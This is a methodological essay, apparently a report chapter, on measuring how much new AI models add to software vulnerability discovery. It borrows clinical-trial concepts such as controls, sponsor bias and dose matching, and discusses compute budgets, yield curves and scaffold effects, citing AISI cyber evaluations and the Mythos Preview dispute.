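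In much of the Mythos Preview dispute, people were estimating different quantities. Anthropic's argument for restricting the model concerned U(access), and its crash test came closest to measuring U(model). Fort's claim that the advantage lies in the surrounding software is about U(system). Both sides could have been right, because a cheap model in an excellent scaffold could match an expensive one in a poor scaffold even if U(model) were large.

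Comparing models as add-ons to existing tools can reverse their ranking. Suppose a team's tools find 40 bugs. Model A finds 30 by itself, but the tools had already found 25 of them. Model B finds 20, including two the tools had already found. Model A finds ten more bugs than Model B, yet it would add five to the team's total while Model B would add 18. Adding a model also costs more than running the tools alone, so a fair comparison gives the tools-only arm the same extra money, perhaps for longer runs of the fuzzers the team already has.

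### Placebo, add-on and active controls

The control is what the other arm receives. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), which FDA later adopted as its E 10 guidance, separates two purposes of a trial: to find out whether a treatment works at all, and to find out how it compares with another treatment.

A placebo control tests whether a treatment works. Patients in the placebo group take an inert pill that looks like the drug, so the groups differ only in the drug's chemical action. Natural recovery, hope and being in a trial affect both groups equally. Bug hunts have an equivalent of natural recovery, because experts who check a report read the code around it and may notice real bugs that the model never mentioned. An evaluator could measure this by sending the experts some plausible reports about randomly chosen functions and counting the bugs they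 confirm anyway. This placebo arm would show whether the model's reports help, but not whether another model's reports help more.

In an add-on trial, all patients receive the standard therapy and are randomly assigned to also receive either the new drug or a placebo. Researchers use this design when leaving patients untreated would be unethical, and it matches the third estimand above. Similarly, a security team would not switch off its scanners to test a new model.

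For most claims about new models, an active control, or active comparator, is the right choice, because hardly anyone now chooses between the latest model and no AI at all. ICH requires that such a trial be able to tell a better treatment from a worse one, which it calls assay sensitivity. Two drugs will look equally good if neither works under the trial's conditions. Similarly, all three models in David and Gervais's test scored zero on the OpenBSD bug. A test can also be too easy to separate models, as in AISLE's first test, where all eight recognised the isolated FreeBSD bug. Neither result is evidence that the models are equally capable.

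ICH also describes external controls, which are patients from another study or an earlier period. It reserves them for unusual circumstances because the groups may differ in ways nobody measured. An older model's published score is an external control when a new model is compared with it, and the risk of such differences is large. For example, Anthropic's crash tests of April and June used different entry points, so comparing one model's June score with another's April score would mostly measure the change in entry points.

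### How sponsors' drugs came to win

Drug companies often pay for trials of their own product against a rival's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined such trials for second-generation antipsychotics, the newer drugs for schizophrenia. It found 42 reports that compared one of these drugs with another, 33 of them sponsored by a drug company. The researchers then replaced the drug names in 30 abstracts of sponsored trials with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and masked the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors rated which drug had done better.

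The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30, or 90%. The two physicians agreed on the winner every time. Among the peer-reviewed abstracts, the sponsor's drug won in 19 of 21. If both drugs had an even chance of winning each trial, a split at least as lopsided as 27 to 3 would occur about once in 120,000 sets of 30 trials. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid, so drug quality can't explain the whole pattern, though it might explain one company's wins.

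Heres and colleagues next read the full reports for features that could have biased the results, and many concerned the dose. By the mid-1990s, studies had put the best range for risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, while competitors consistently used higher doses, in some trials up to 12 mg. By contrast, trials often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was more effective. Some trials also raised one drug's dose slowly, which matters when a study lasts only a few weeks. Others did not make clear whether they had excluded patients who had already failed to improve on the older drug.

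None of this proves that the doses caused the wins. Heres and colleagues acknowledged that only rerunning a trial without the flaw could show that. They thought most of the problems were subtle and not deliberate. They also found that sponsored trials often had better methods than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients per group.

Later evidence supports the concern about doses. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants, found clozapine superior to risperidone when the clozapine dose was above 400 mg a day. Several of the trials that Heres and colleagues criticised had average clozapine doses below that level. Publicly funded trials can have the same problem. In CATIE, a large US government trial, the typical ziprasidone dose was 30% below the equivalent of the olanzapine dose, according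 to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*.

### The under-dosed baseline model

An AI model's budget is comparable to a drug's dose, and the prompt and tools affect how much the model can do with that budget. An evaluator can make an older model look weak by giving it one call where the new model gets hundreds, withholding a debugger, or reusing a prompt written for the new model. These choices can have a large effect. On the OpenBSD bug, Opus 4.6 failed in Semgrep's simple setup and succeeded in Vidoc's scaffold, so a new model would look more impressive if the evaluator used the Semgrep result as the baseline.

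The choice of programs can bias a comparison. If an older model has already searched the code and maintainers have fixed what it found, the remaining bugs are the ones it missed, which favours the new model. ICH warns of a similar bias in drug trials that enrol many patients who have already failed on the older drug. It says such a trial can be useful if it randomly assigns these patients to the new drug or the one that failed. Evaluators can similarly run the old model again on the same leftover code. It will find some bugs it missed the first time because runs vary, and those bugs are not uplift from the new model.

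A drug trial's sponsor nearly always wants its product to win, but a model developer's interest is less predictable. When it sells access to the model, it benefits from showing a large uplift. When a safety framework would require costly safeguards for a "material" uplift, it benefits from showing a small one, which it could get by testing the new model badly or choosing an unusually strong baseline. A company that sells scaffolds benefits from finding that models hardly matter. Readers therefore need to know who ran the comparison and which decision it was meant to support.

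Heres and colleagues suggest letting the rival manufacturer propose the dose and schedule for its own drug. An evaluator could likewise ask the baseline model's developer, or a team that uses it every day, for the prompt, tools and settings, and spend as much effort tuning the baseline as tuning the new model. The evaluator can also check the setup easily by first running the baseline on a task where its score is already known. If it scores well below its usual result, the evaluator should fix the setup before comparing the models.

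### Which baselines security papers use

Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on AI security agents from January 2023 to March 2026 and recorded what each paper compared its agent with. A paper could use several baselines, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Baseline | Share of papers | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security tools without AI | 36% | The agent against established automation |
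| Other AI agents | 28% | The model, the scaffold or both |
| Earlier machine-learning methods | 27% | Progress over older kinds of AI |
| The same agent with a part removed | 26% | The value of that part |
| Humans | 12% | The agent against people |
| A plain language model | 9% | The value of the scaffold |

Four papers had no matching baseline. The review also covers intrusion detection, incident response and other security work, so the shares for bug finding alone may differ.

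The most important comparison for claims about new models keeps the scaffold the same and changes the model. The table puts it under "other AI agents" instead of in a separate row, along with comparisons that change only the scaffold or change both. The plain-model baseline keeps the model and removes the scaffold. For example, one penetration-testing study compared its interactive agent with a single plan written by GPT-4. That comparison is good evidence about the agent's design, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 was better than its predecessor.

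Only 32% of the papers reported cost, tokens or a similar measure of efficiency. For the rest, readers cannot check whether the winning system simply used more compute. Even papers that report such a measure may give it only for their own agent.

### Attackers do not match budgets

A criminal group or an intelligence agency will build the best scaffold it can for the new model and spend whatever the target is worth, even if that exceeds the evaluation's budget. On this view, a compute-matched comparison is a fair way to compare models but a misleading measure of the danger they pose.

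Part of the objection is about the size of the budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model and a new one each find 10 bugs for $1,000, but for $100,000 the old model finds 12 and the new one finds 60. A matched comparison gives an uplift of zero at $1,000 and 48 bugs at $100,000. The $1,000 result would badly mislead anyone facing an attacker with $100,000 to spend. Both models should still get the same budget, because a given attacker has the same money whichever model it uses.

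The rest of the objection runs together two quantities. A model's maximum capability is the most that an attacker could achieve with it, over all the scaffolds and budgets within that attacker's reach:

C(m) = max E[Y(m, s, b)]

Marginal uplift is the difference between C for the new model and C for the best alternative the attacker could get. Each model gets its own best scaffold, and both face the same spending limit.

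A model with a given test score can offer attackers different advantages, depending on which other models they can use. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the economist Thomas Mosk reports results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's version of ExploitBench, which scores the share of attack goals that a model achieves. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Mythos Preview's margin is therefore 16.5 points for an attacker who can use GPT-5.5, and 35.8 for one who can only download GLM-5.2. The margin also depends on the date, since none of those three alternatives was out when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The public versions of the US models restrict risky cyber work, so the margin over GPT-5.5 may be larger for an attacker who cannot get past the restrictions.

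Maximum capability is the right quantity for deciding how securely to store a model, how strong its safeguards must be and what defenders should prepare for. AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, though the network had no active defenders. A company with a similar network should worry about that whatever other models can do. (On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16.)

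The decision whether to restrict one particular model, as in the dispute over Mythos Preview, depends on its marginal uplift. But if a release policy considers only marginal uplift, small increases can add up unnoticed. If each of five successive models is 10% more capable than the one before, each increase may seem immaterial, yet the fifth model is 61% more capable than the starting point. Release decisions therefore need both marginal and cumulative uplift, with at least one baseline that stays fixed over the years.

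### When nobody can assign the arms

Sometimes a developer decides who gets access to a model before the evaluation. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, which were among the largest software makers in the world. Comparing them with non-members would confuse the effect of the model with the effect of being a large software maker like Microsoft.

Mosk handled this with a difference-in-differences design. It measures how much the outcome changed in the group with access and subtracts the change in a group without it:

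D = (G after − G before) − (C after − C before)

Here G is the average for the Glasswing firms and C is the average for the comparison firms. The subtraction removes lasting differences in size and any trend shared by both groups. It works only if the two groups would have changed in the same proportion without the programme.

The Glasswing group was the twelve launch partners plus IBM, which joined in May 2026. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms had barred from using any of its models since September 2025. Mosk counted the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in each firm's products for each month from October 2025 to September 2026 and used log(1 + N) as the outcome, where N is the monthly count. The logarithm turns proportional changes into differences, so a rise from 100 to 200 vulnerabilities is treated about the same as a rise from 10 to 20.

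The estimate of D is 0.784, with a standard error of 0.206. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by roughly 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The starting average was 29 per firm per month, so this is about 36 more for each firm, or about 470 more a month across the group. An increase of 36 isn't typical of the firms, though. Microsoft went from about 100 disclosures a month before the launch to 592 from June onwards, while the Linux Foundation went from 8.9 to 9.5.

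The result held up under several checks. When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, the estimate was close to zero (−0.034), as expected if the method does not create false effects. Allowing the Glasswing firms their own upward trend gave 0.687. Leaving out one firm at a time gave estimates from 0.691 (without Google) to 0.872 (without the Linux Foundation). The extra disclosures also do not appear to be a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

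The estimate falls most when the comparison firms change. Against 26 large firms from outside China, D is 0.339, or about 40%, and the evidence that it differs from zero is weaker. The non-Chinese firms are the more relevant comparison for estimating what Mythos Preview adds to the best public models, because they could use public American models, while the Chinese firms had to rely mostly on domestic models that were further behind. The 0.339 estimate may be too low because it covers only April and May, before the programme expanded, and the effect in the Chinese comparison was smaller in the first months. Some of the 26 firms may also have had early access themselves, since Anthropic gave it to more than 40 organisations that it did not name.

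Along with access, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The full amount would cover more than five million runs at the average of under $20 per run in its OpenBSD search. The comparison firms received no such credits, so part of the 0.784 may be the effect of a very large budget. Partners may also have moved engineers onto bug hunting because they had joined a prominent programme, and publicity may have drawn outside researchers to their products.

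Mosk's breakdown by finder gives a rough idea of how much of the rise in reported bugs Mythos Preview can explain. Bugs that the Glasswing firms credited to their own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month. This is the best evidence of a direct effect, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Outside reports also roughly tripled, although independent researchers had no access to the model. Some of those reports may have come from other organisations that did have access, including Anthropic. Better public models could explain some of the rest, but they should also have helped people find bugs in Chinese products, and independent researchers' reports on those rose only from 113 to 142 a month.

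Nobody can use these data to separate the effect of the model from the effects of the money and attention. That would have been possible if, when Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June, it had chosen at random which went first and given those still waiting the same amount of credits to spend on Opus 4.8.

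## Matching the budget

Budgets that are equal in one unit, such as tokens, can be very unequal in another, such as dollars. DeepBinary, the Windows benchmark by Kim and colleagues, gave every model 36 million output tokens in total. The searches cost about $210 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $4,300 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,800 for Claude Opus 5, calculated by multiplying each model's bug count by its cost per bug. The price of Opus's search would have covered more than 45 runs of DeepSeek's. A comparison at one budget can't show whether those repeats would have found many new bugs, because that depends on how the bug count grows with spending.

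### What each unit favours

| Unit | Favours | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Expensive models, and models that read a lot but write little | Reading costs nothing |
| Total tokens | Agents that keep their working text short | Cheap re-reading counts as much as new reasoning |
| Dollars | Cheap models | Prices change |
| Raw computation | Small models, which get more tokens for the same computation | Outsiders can rarely calculate it |
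| Runs | Models that work for a long time in each run | One run can cost a hundred times as much as another |
| Elapsed time | Fast models on fast servers | Results depend on the provider's hardware |
| Human steering hours | Systems that spend heavily on computation to avoid needing help | An hour of an expert's time is worth more than an hour of a novice's |

The most literal way to match compute is to give each model the same number of arithmetic operations. As a rough rule, a model does two operations per active parameter for each token. The total is easy to work out for open-weight models, but the developers of most closed models don't publish parameter counts, so this method is hard to use.

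Elapsed time is the right unit when speed matters, such as when defenders need to find a bug before attackers do. Otherwise it can favor faster models even though the buyer doesn't need the speed. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (2026) gave four models 600 seconds per run to find faults in text-based programs. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each made more than 50 calls per run and found 27 and 24 faults, respectively. GPT-5.5 made about 17 calls per run and found 18 faults, and DeepSeek V4 Pro made 13 and found 16. The slower models might have caught up with more time.

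Human help is the easiest cost to leave out. Niels Provos, who added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, described on APNIC's blog how he used public models to find the bug again. His scaffold identified it with Sonnet 4.6 but produced no working trigger, so he steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it crashed a live system. He estimates that the tokens for one investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet or $150 with Opus, but this leaves out his time. If his time were worth $100 an hour, one hour of steering would cost more than three Sonnet investigations. His later investigations mostly ran without steering, although he still guided some of the final checks.

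Provos's runs also show how a token limit can penalise a model that is cheaper per token. Sonnet used about 10 million tokens per investigation, while the open-weight GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million at roughly the same cost. A cap of 10 million tokens would have stopped GLM well before it finished, but a spending cap somewhat above $30 probably would not have.

### Counting tokens and pricing them

An agent normally resends its whole conversation to the model on every turn. If each of 100 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation grows to 200,000 tokens, but the model processes about 10 million in total. To avoid repeating that work, providers cache text they have already processed and charge less for reading it again.

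Cached input costs much less than new input. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists Opus 4.6 prices per million tokens of $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. At those prices, 50 million tokens could cost from $25, if all were cached input, to $1,250, if all were output. In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), caching cut the cost of running agents by 41% to 80%, depending on the model.

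*Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search* (2026) gives the cost of a run as:

C = p_hit T_hit + p_miss T_miss + p_out T_out

Each T is a number of tokens and each p is the price per token. "Hit" means input read from the cache, "miss" means other input, and "out" means output. Some providers also charge for writing text to the cache, which adds a fourth term. Of the four methods in that study, the one that used the most tokens got 94% of its input from the cache, while the others got between 16% and 36%. Comparing the methods by total tokens would therefore exaggerate the cost of the one that used the most.

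Providers often hide the text of a model's reasoning but still charge for it as output, so an evaluator who counts only the visible output will miss the reasoning tokens. Adding them to the provider's output total can count them twice, because that total may already include them, as it did in *Beyond a Better Score* (2026).

Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model's tokenizer, the software that divides the text, produces 30% more tokens than another's from the same source code. Under an equal cap on input tokens, that model can read 23% less code. An evaluator can measure the difference by running both tokenizers on the target code before the study.

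Measuring the budget in dollars avoids the tokenizer problem, but the result then depends on prices at the time. *Beyond a Better Score* gives the date its researchers looked up prices, 24 September 2026. If a study also publishes its counts for each type of token, readers can recalculate the costs when prices change.

### Where the tokens go

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) traced how AI agents use tokens when looking for bugs. The October study used CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source C and C++ projects. Each agent received a vulnerable program and the entry point of its fuzzer, but no description of the flaw. It had two hours to build an input that crashed the program. Each of four agents tried ten tasks in five configurations. The 200 runs used 777 million tokens in total.

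Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens. Working out what might be wrong and how to trigger it took another 17.3%. These shares depend heavily on how each step is labeled. With the first automatic labels, they were 55.8% and 4.8%, and a review then moved about 3,000 steps from the first category to the second. In a blind check of 200 random steps, human reviewers agreed with 94% of the revised labels.

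Elapsed time and tokens go to different work. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) found that testing guesses took 73.8% of the elapsed time across 300 bug hunts by the model Qwen3.8-Flash. The two studies used different models and categories, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason for the contrast is that compiling and running a program takes a long time but few tokens. If so, a tight time limit would hurt agents that test their guesses carefully, and a tight token limit would hurt agents that read a lot of code.

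Lu and Chen also ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in three scaffolds. Their cost totals include failed runs:

| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

The most expensive scaffold cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest and solved half as many tasks. Lu and Chen suspect that EnIGMA and Cybench cut old text from the conversation too crudely, so the model had to repeat its analysis. Each task was run only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the differences are large enough that a budget of "$50 of DeepSeek" means little unless the evaluator also names the scaffold.

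The budget should also include helper models. One add-on, Revelio, uses a separate model to suggest likely bugs before the main agent starts. It cut the main model's cost in Codex by 39%, but Lu and Chen found that the total cost, including the helper, rose by 15%.

### Equal runs and equal dollars

Suppose Model A finds a particular bug in 2% of its runs, at $20 per run. Model B finds it in only 0.5%, at $2 per run. (Both sets of figures are invented.)

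If one run finds the bug with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that k runs all miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one find is therefore:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 50 runs each, Model A has a 1 − 0.98^50 = 63.6% chance of finding the bug and Model B has a 1 − 0.995^50 = 22.2% chance. But Model A's 50 runs cost $1,000, while Model B's cost $100. With $1,000 each, Model A still gets 50 runs and a 63.6% chance, while Model B gets 500 runs and a 91.8% chance.

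The average cost per find, including failed runs, is the cost of a run divided by p. This is $1,000 for Model A and $400 for Model B. Quoting only the $20 or $2 for the successful run would repeat the hindsight error of quoting $50 for the OpenBSD bug. These figures leave out the cost of checking false reports, which could add more to Model B's total because the same budget buys ten times as many runs to check.

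The formula assumes that runs are independent and that each has the same chance p of success. This is often wrong for language models, because a model may make the same mistake about a piece of code on every run. The assumption also fails when p is an average over different programs. Suppose Model B finds the bug 5% of the time in one program out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average is still 0.5%, but with 500 runs on a randomly chosen program, its chance of success is about 10% instead of the 91.8% the formula gives. Detecting this problem requires repeated runs on each program, not just one run on each of many programs.

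*The History Is the Detector* (2026) gives an example of replacing one expensive run with several cheap ones. Several models checked the same 8,115 possible bugs in Pillow, an image library. A run of GPT-5-mini cost about $161 and a run of GPT-5.5 about $900. Ten GPT-5-mini runs together covered 97% to 99% of what each stronger model had reported, but they cost about $1,610. The price of one GPT-5.5 run would buy five or six GPT-5-mini runs, with somewhat lower coverage. The repeated runs also stopped before testing whether the bugs were real, so the reports were unconfirmed.

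### Yield curves

A comparison of models at one budget may not hold at others, so it is safer to plot the number of confirmed findings, or yield, at every budget up to the limit. This doesn't require extra runs if the logs show how much an arm had spent when it found each bug, because the evaluator can then count the findings at any smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) builds its curves this way, by applying lower spending limits to completed runs. One weakness is that an agent that knows its budget is small might work differently from one stopped partway through a large budget.

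At any budget B, the uplift U is the gap between the new model's curve and the old model's:

U(B) = Y_new(B) − Y_old(B)

A second measure compares what the two models cost for the same result. If B_new(y) and B_old(y) are the smallest budgets at which each model reaches yield y, the cost ratio is:

R(y) = B_old(y) / B_new(y)

A ratio of 3 means the old model needs three times as much money to do as well as the new one. For both measures, Model A in the invented example is the new model, Model B is the old one, and the yield is the chance of finding the bug.

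| Budget each | Model A | Model B | Uplift of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 9.6% | 22.2% | −13 points |
| $1,000 | 63.6% | 91.8% | −28 points |
| $10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0 points |

For a 90% chance of finding the bug, Model A needs 114 runs, or $2,280, and Model B needs 460 runs, or $920. Model B therefore costs about 0.40 times as much as Model A, and this ratio is about the same for any other target. The uplift changes with the budget because neither model finds much at the lowest budgets and both find the bug at the highest. The cost ratio also implies that Model A's price would have to fall by about 60%, to $8 per run, to match Model B's cost, and further to change the ranking.

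Sometimes the curves cross, and neither model is better at every budget. This happens if Model B can find the bug in only one program out of ten, as above, while Model A keeps its 2% chance in all of them. At $40, Model B leads 6.4% to 4.0%. The curves cross at just under $100, and at $1,000 Model A leads 63.6% to 10%. Naming a single winner would mislead readers whose budgets fall on the other side of the crossing point, so the evaluator should report that point and let readers compare it with their own budgets.

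Curves can also still be rising when the budget runs out. The uplift at the limit is then correct for that budget, but the gap could grow, shrink or reverse with a larger one. The results may also only give a bound on the cost ratio. If the new model finds 50 bugs for $1,000 and the old one has found 40 when it reaches a $10,000 limit, the old model's cost for 50 bugs is more than 10 times the new one's. DeepBinary's curves were probably still rising at the limit, since Sol's count more than doubled between 1 million and 3 million tokens per component. On average, each model had inspected only 9% to 27% of a component's functions by the end.

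### Why each further bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the yield of fuzzers grows with the number of machines. They used more than four CPU-years of data from two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice the machines, a fuzzer found the same bugs in half the time. But finding a steadily growing number of new bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines, so each extra bug might require doubling them. (They simulated the extra machines by compressing the timestamps of real runs, and assumed that machines could share progress without delay.)

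Their explanation starts from the same formula as the two-model example. If bug i turns up in any one test with probability p_i, the expected number of different bugs after n tests is:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose a program has five bugs, which turn up in one test out of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 respectively. The expected number of bugs found is 0.8 after 10 tests, 1.7 after 100, 2.7 after 1,000 and 3.7 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in effort finds about one more bug, because it makes only the next rarest one likely to turn up. The pattern depends on this wide spread of probabilities. Böhme and Falk point out that their law would not hold if all bugs were equally hard to find.

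On a curve like this, a large difference in efficiency can look like a small uplift. A fuzzer ten times as efficient would find only about one more of the five bugs at any budget in that range, so a comparison that reported only the extra bug would hide the tenfold difference.

Unlike random testers, AI agents read code and learn from failed attempts, so a better model may find a "rare" bug on its first try. Security researchers told Böhme and Falk something similar about better fuzzers, and one argued that smarter methods can reduce the resources needed to find a given bug by orders of magnitude. The law describes the effect of putting more resources into the same tool, not of switching to a different one, such as a new model.

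### The AI Security Institute's study

AISI found the same flattening with language models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised success by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., June 2026) extended this work to seven benchmarks. The main experiment ran six models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. All six used the same simple scaffold, which summarised older parts of the conversation when it grew too long and let the model submit more than one answer. Each model made five attempts at each task without feedback and five more in which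 it was told whether each answer was right.

The two cybersecurity tests came from earlier AISI work with a closely similar setup, though not the fully controlled design of the main experiment. One was a set of 71 hacking challenges with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The other was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million. Each model made five attempts per task, and the limits covered input, output and reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues plot the scores as curves without printing the values, but they do report which curves were still rising at the limit:

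| Model | Released | Hacking challenges, at 50 million tokens | The Last Ones, at 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Rising | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Rising | Not tested |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Rising | Flat, at a low score |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Rising | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | November 2025 | Rising | Rising |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | December 2025 | Rising | Not tested |
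| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Rising | Rising |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Rising | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Rising | Rising |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Rising | Flat, at a high score |

McFadyen and colleagues count a model as "rising" if its gain from the last doubling of the budget, divided by log₁₀ 2 to express it per tenfold increase, is at least one percentage point. This is a low threshold, since with 71 challenges and five attempts each, two late successes out of 355 attempts are enough to meet it. The column therefore shows that no model had completely levelled off, but not how much more any of them could have gained.

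The differences between generations are clearer. On the hacking challenges, newer models almost always scored higher at the limit. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a model could solve a typical challenge (in at least two of the five attempts) rose by about 49 percentage points. On the challenges each could solve, the newest model needed roughly a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. On the 27 challenges that every model could solve, it needed about 40% as many.

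A small budget can hide much of this progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures ability by the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. At the frontier, that length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget. No model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so at 10 million they would all have looked equally unable to finish it.

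More budget does not always help. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested agents on flaws in the business rules of real applications, such as letting one user act on another's data. Its researchers first allowed 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, then raised both limits for ten tasks. Only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded, five of them within the original limits, and seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. (Another 21 attempts ended in refusals or other blocks.)

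### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can spend a fixed budget on one long run or divide it among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on their five main benchmarks, but not on the cyber tests. They split the same total number of tokens across ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
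|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the budget helped most on the last two benchmarks, where models answered questions without tools. On the first three, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget exceeded roughly 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Below that, each attempt probably ran out of tokens before it had made enough progress. Bug hunting is more like those three benchmarks. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath.

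The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k is harder to apply because p, the chance that a single run succeeds, depends on how long the run may last. For a fixed budget, halving the length of the runs doubles k but may reduce p by more than half. The best split can differ between models, so requiring the same split for both could favour one of them. Unlike in these benchmarks, splitting an open-ended search has the added benefit that separate runs can look at different files and find different bugs.

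McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models under the same rules and at matched budgets across a wide range. They also want evaluators to report how many attempts a model gets, what feedback it receives and how the budget is divided. Few do so now. Of the 61 sources the team reviewed, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

### Choosing a range and a stopping rule

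The following procedure puts these findings into practice for a comparison of two models.

1. Choose the main unit to suit the decision. A buyer should use dollars, and a team racing attackers should use elapsed time. For tracking progress between models, total tokens are a reasonable choice if the study also reports dollars. Record all the other units anyway, with each type of token counted separately and the date of the prices.

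2. Run a small pilot on programs outside the main study. Try several run lengths for each model and calculate the cost per success, including failures. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this cost first falls as runs get longer, then rises as hopeless runs drag on. The low point is a good starting length for a run. Fix each model's split between long and short runs before the main study begins.

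3. Set the bottom of the range at the least that a realistic user would spend, and the top at the most that the relevant buyer or attacker would. If the top is unaffordable, report the result as applying only up to the limit actually tested. A range from $100 to $10,000 per program, with readings at $100, $300, $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, would show most crossings. Runs may cost less than expected. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

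4. Charge everything to the arm that uses it, including failed runs, retries, helper models and human steering. Record the cost of runs lost to a provider's server failures separately. If the agent crashes its own scaffold, the arm pays.

5. Write the stopping rule before looking at any results. One possible rule is to double the budget for both models until the last doubling adds less than 5% to each model's confirmed findings, or until both reach the top of the range. Require this twice in a row, because one quiet doubling may be luck. Never stop one model early because it is behind, and never extend the search only for the model that is still finding bugs.

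6. Publish both curves, the uplift at each reading and the cost ratio at several yields. Mark any curve that was still rising at the end. If one model never reached a given yield, report the cost ratio as a bound.

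## Separating the model from its scaffold

A comparison of two models with equal budgets can still be unfair if one has a better scaffold. In DeepBinary, for example, some of GPT-6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5 may come from its scaffold, Codex. An evaluator can give every model the same scaffold, give each model the one that suits it best, or run every model in every scaffold.

### Shared, own-best and crossed designs

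In a shared design, all the models work in the same scaffold. The difference between their results is U(model), the uplift from swapping only the model, but this measurement holds only for that scaffold. The design is unfair when the scaffold suits one model better than the others, as Cloudflare's probably did after the company rebuilt it around Mythos Preview.

A scaffold can also favour a model by accident. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three sets of computer tasks. One scaffold, OpenHands, ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them by Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Another scaffold, PI, sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs there hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most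 commands in PI and did well there.

A shared scaffold sometimes hides a real difference between models. Evron's *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) presents a file that six bug-finding scaffolds dropped before their models saw the code, five of them without reporting it. If a shared scaffold drops a vulnerable file, both models miss the flaw and appear equally good. Looking for a neutral scaffold doesn't solve the problem either, because in *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), four different models came first across 26 configurations of the same test.

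An own-best design runs each model in the scaffold where it does best. With equal budgets, it estimates the marginal uplift that matters to a serious buyer or attacker. The comparison is unfair if the evaluator searches harder for one model's best scaffold than for the other's. Evaluators often use each vendor's own scaffold as a shortcut, but Li and colleagues found that Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its highest score on only two of the three task sets, and Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest. Picking the highest of many scores also inflates the result, because the top score was probably a little lucky. The evaluator should therefore choose the scaffolds on one set of programs and compare the models on another.

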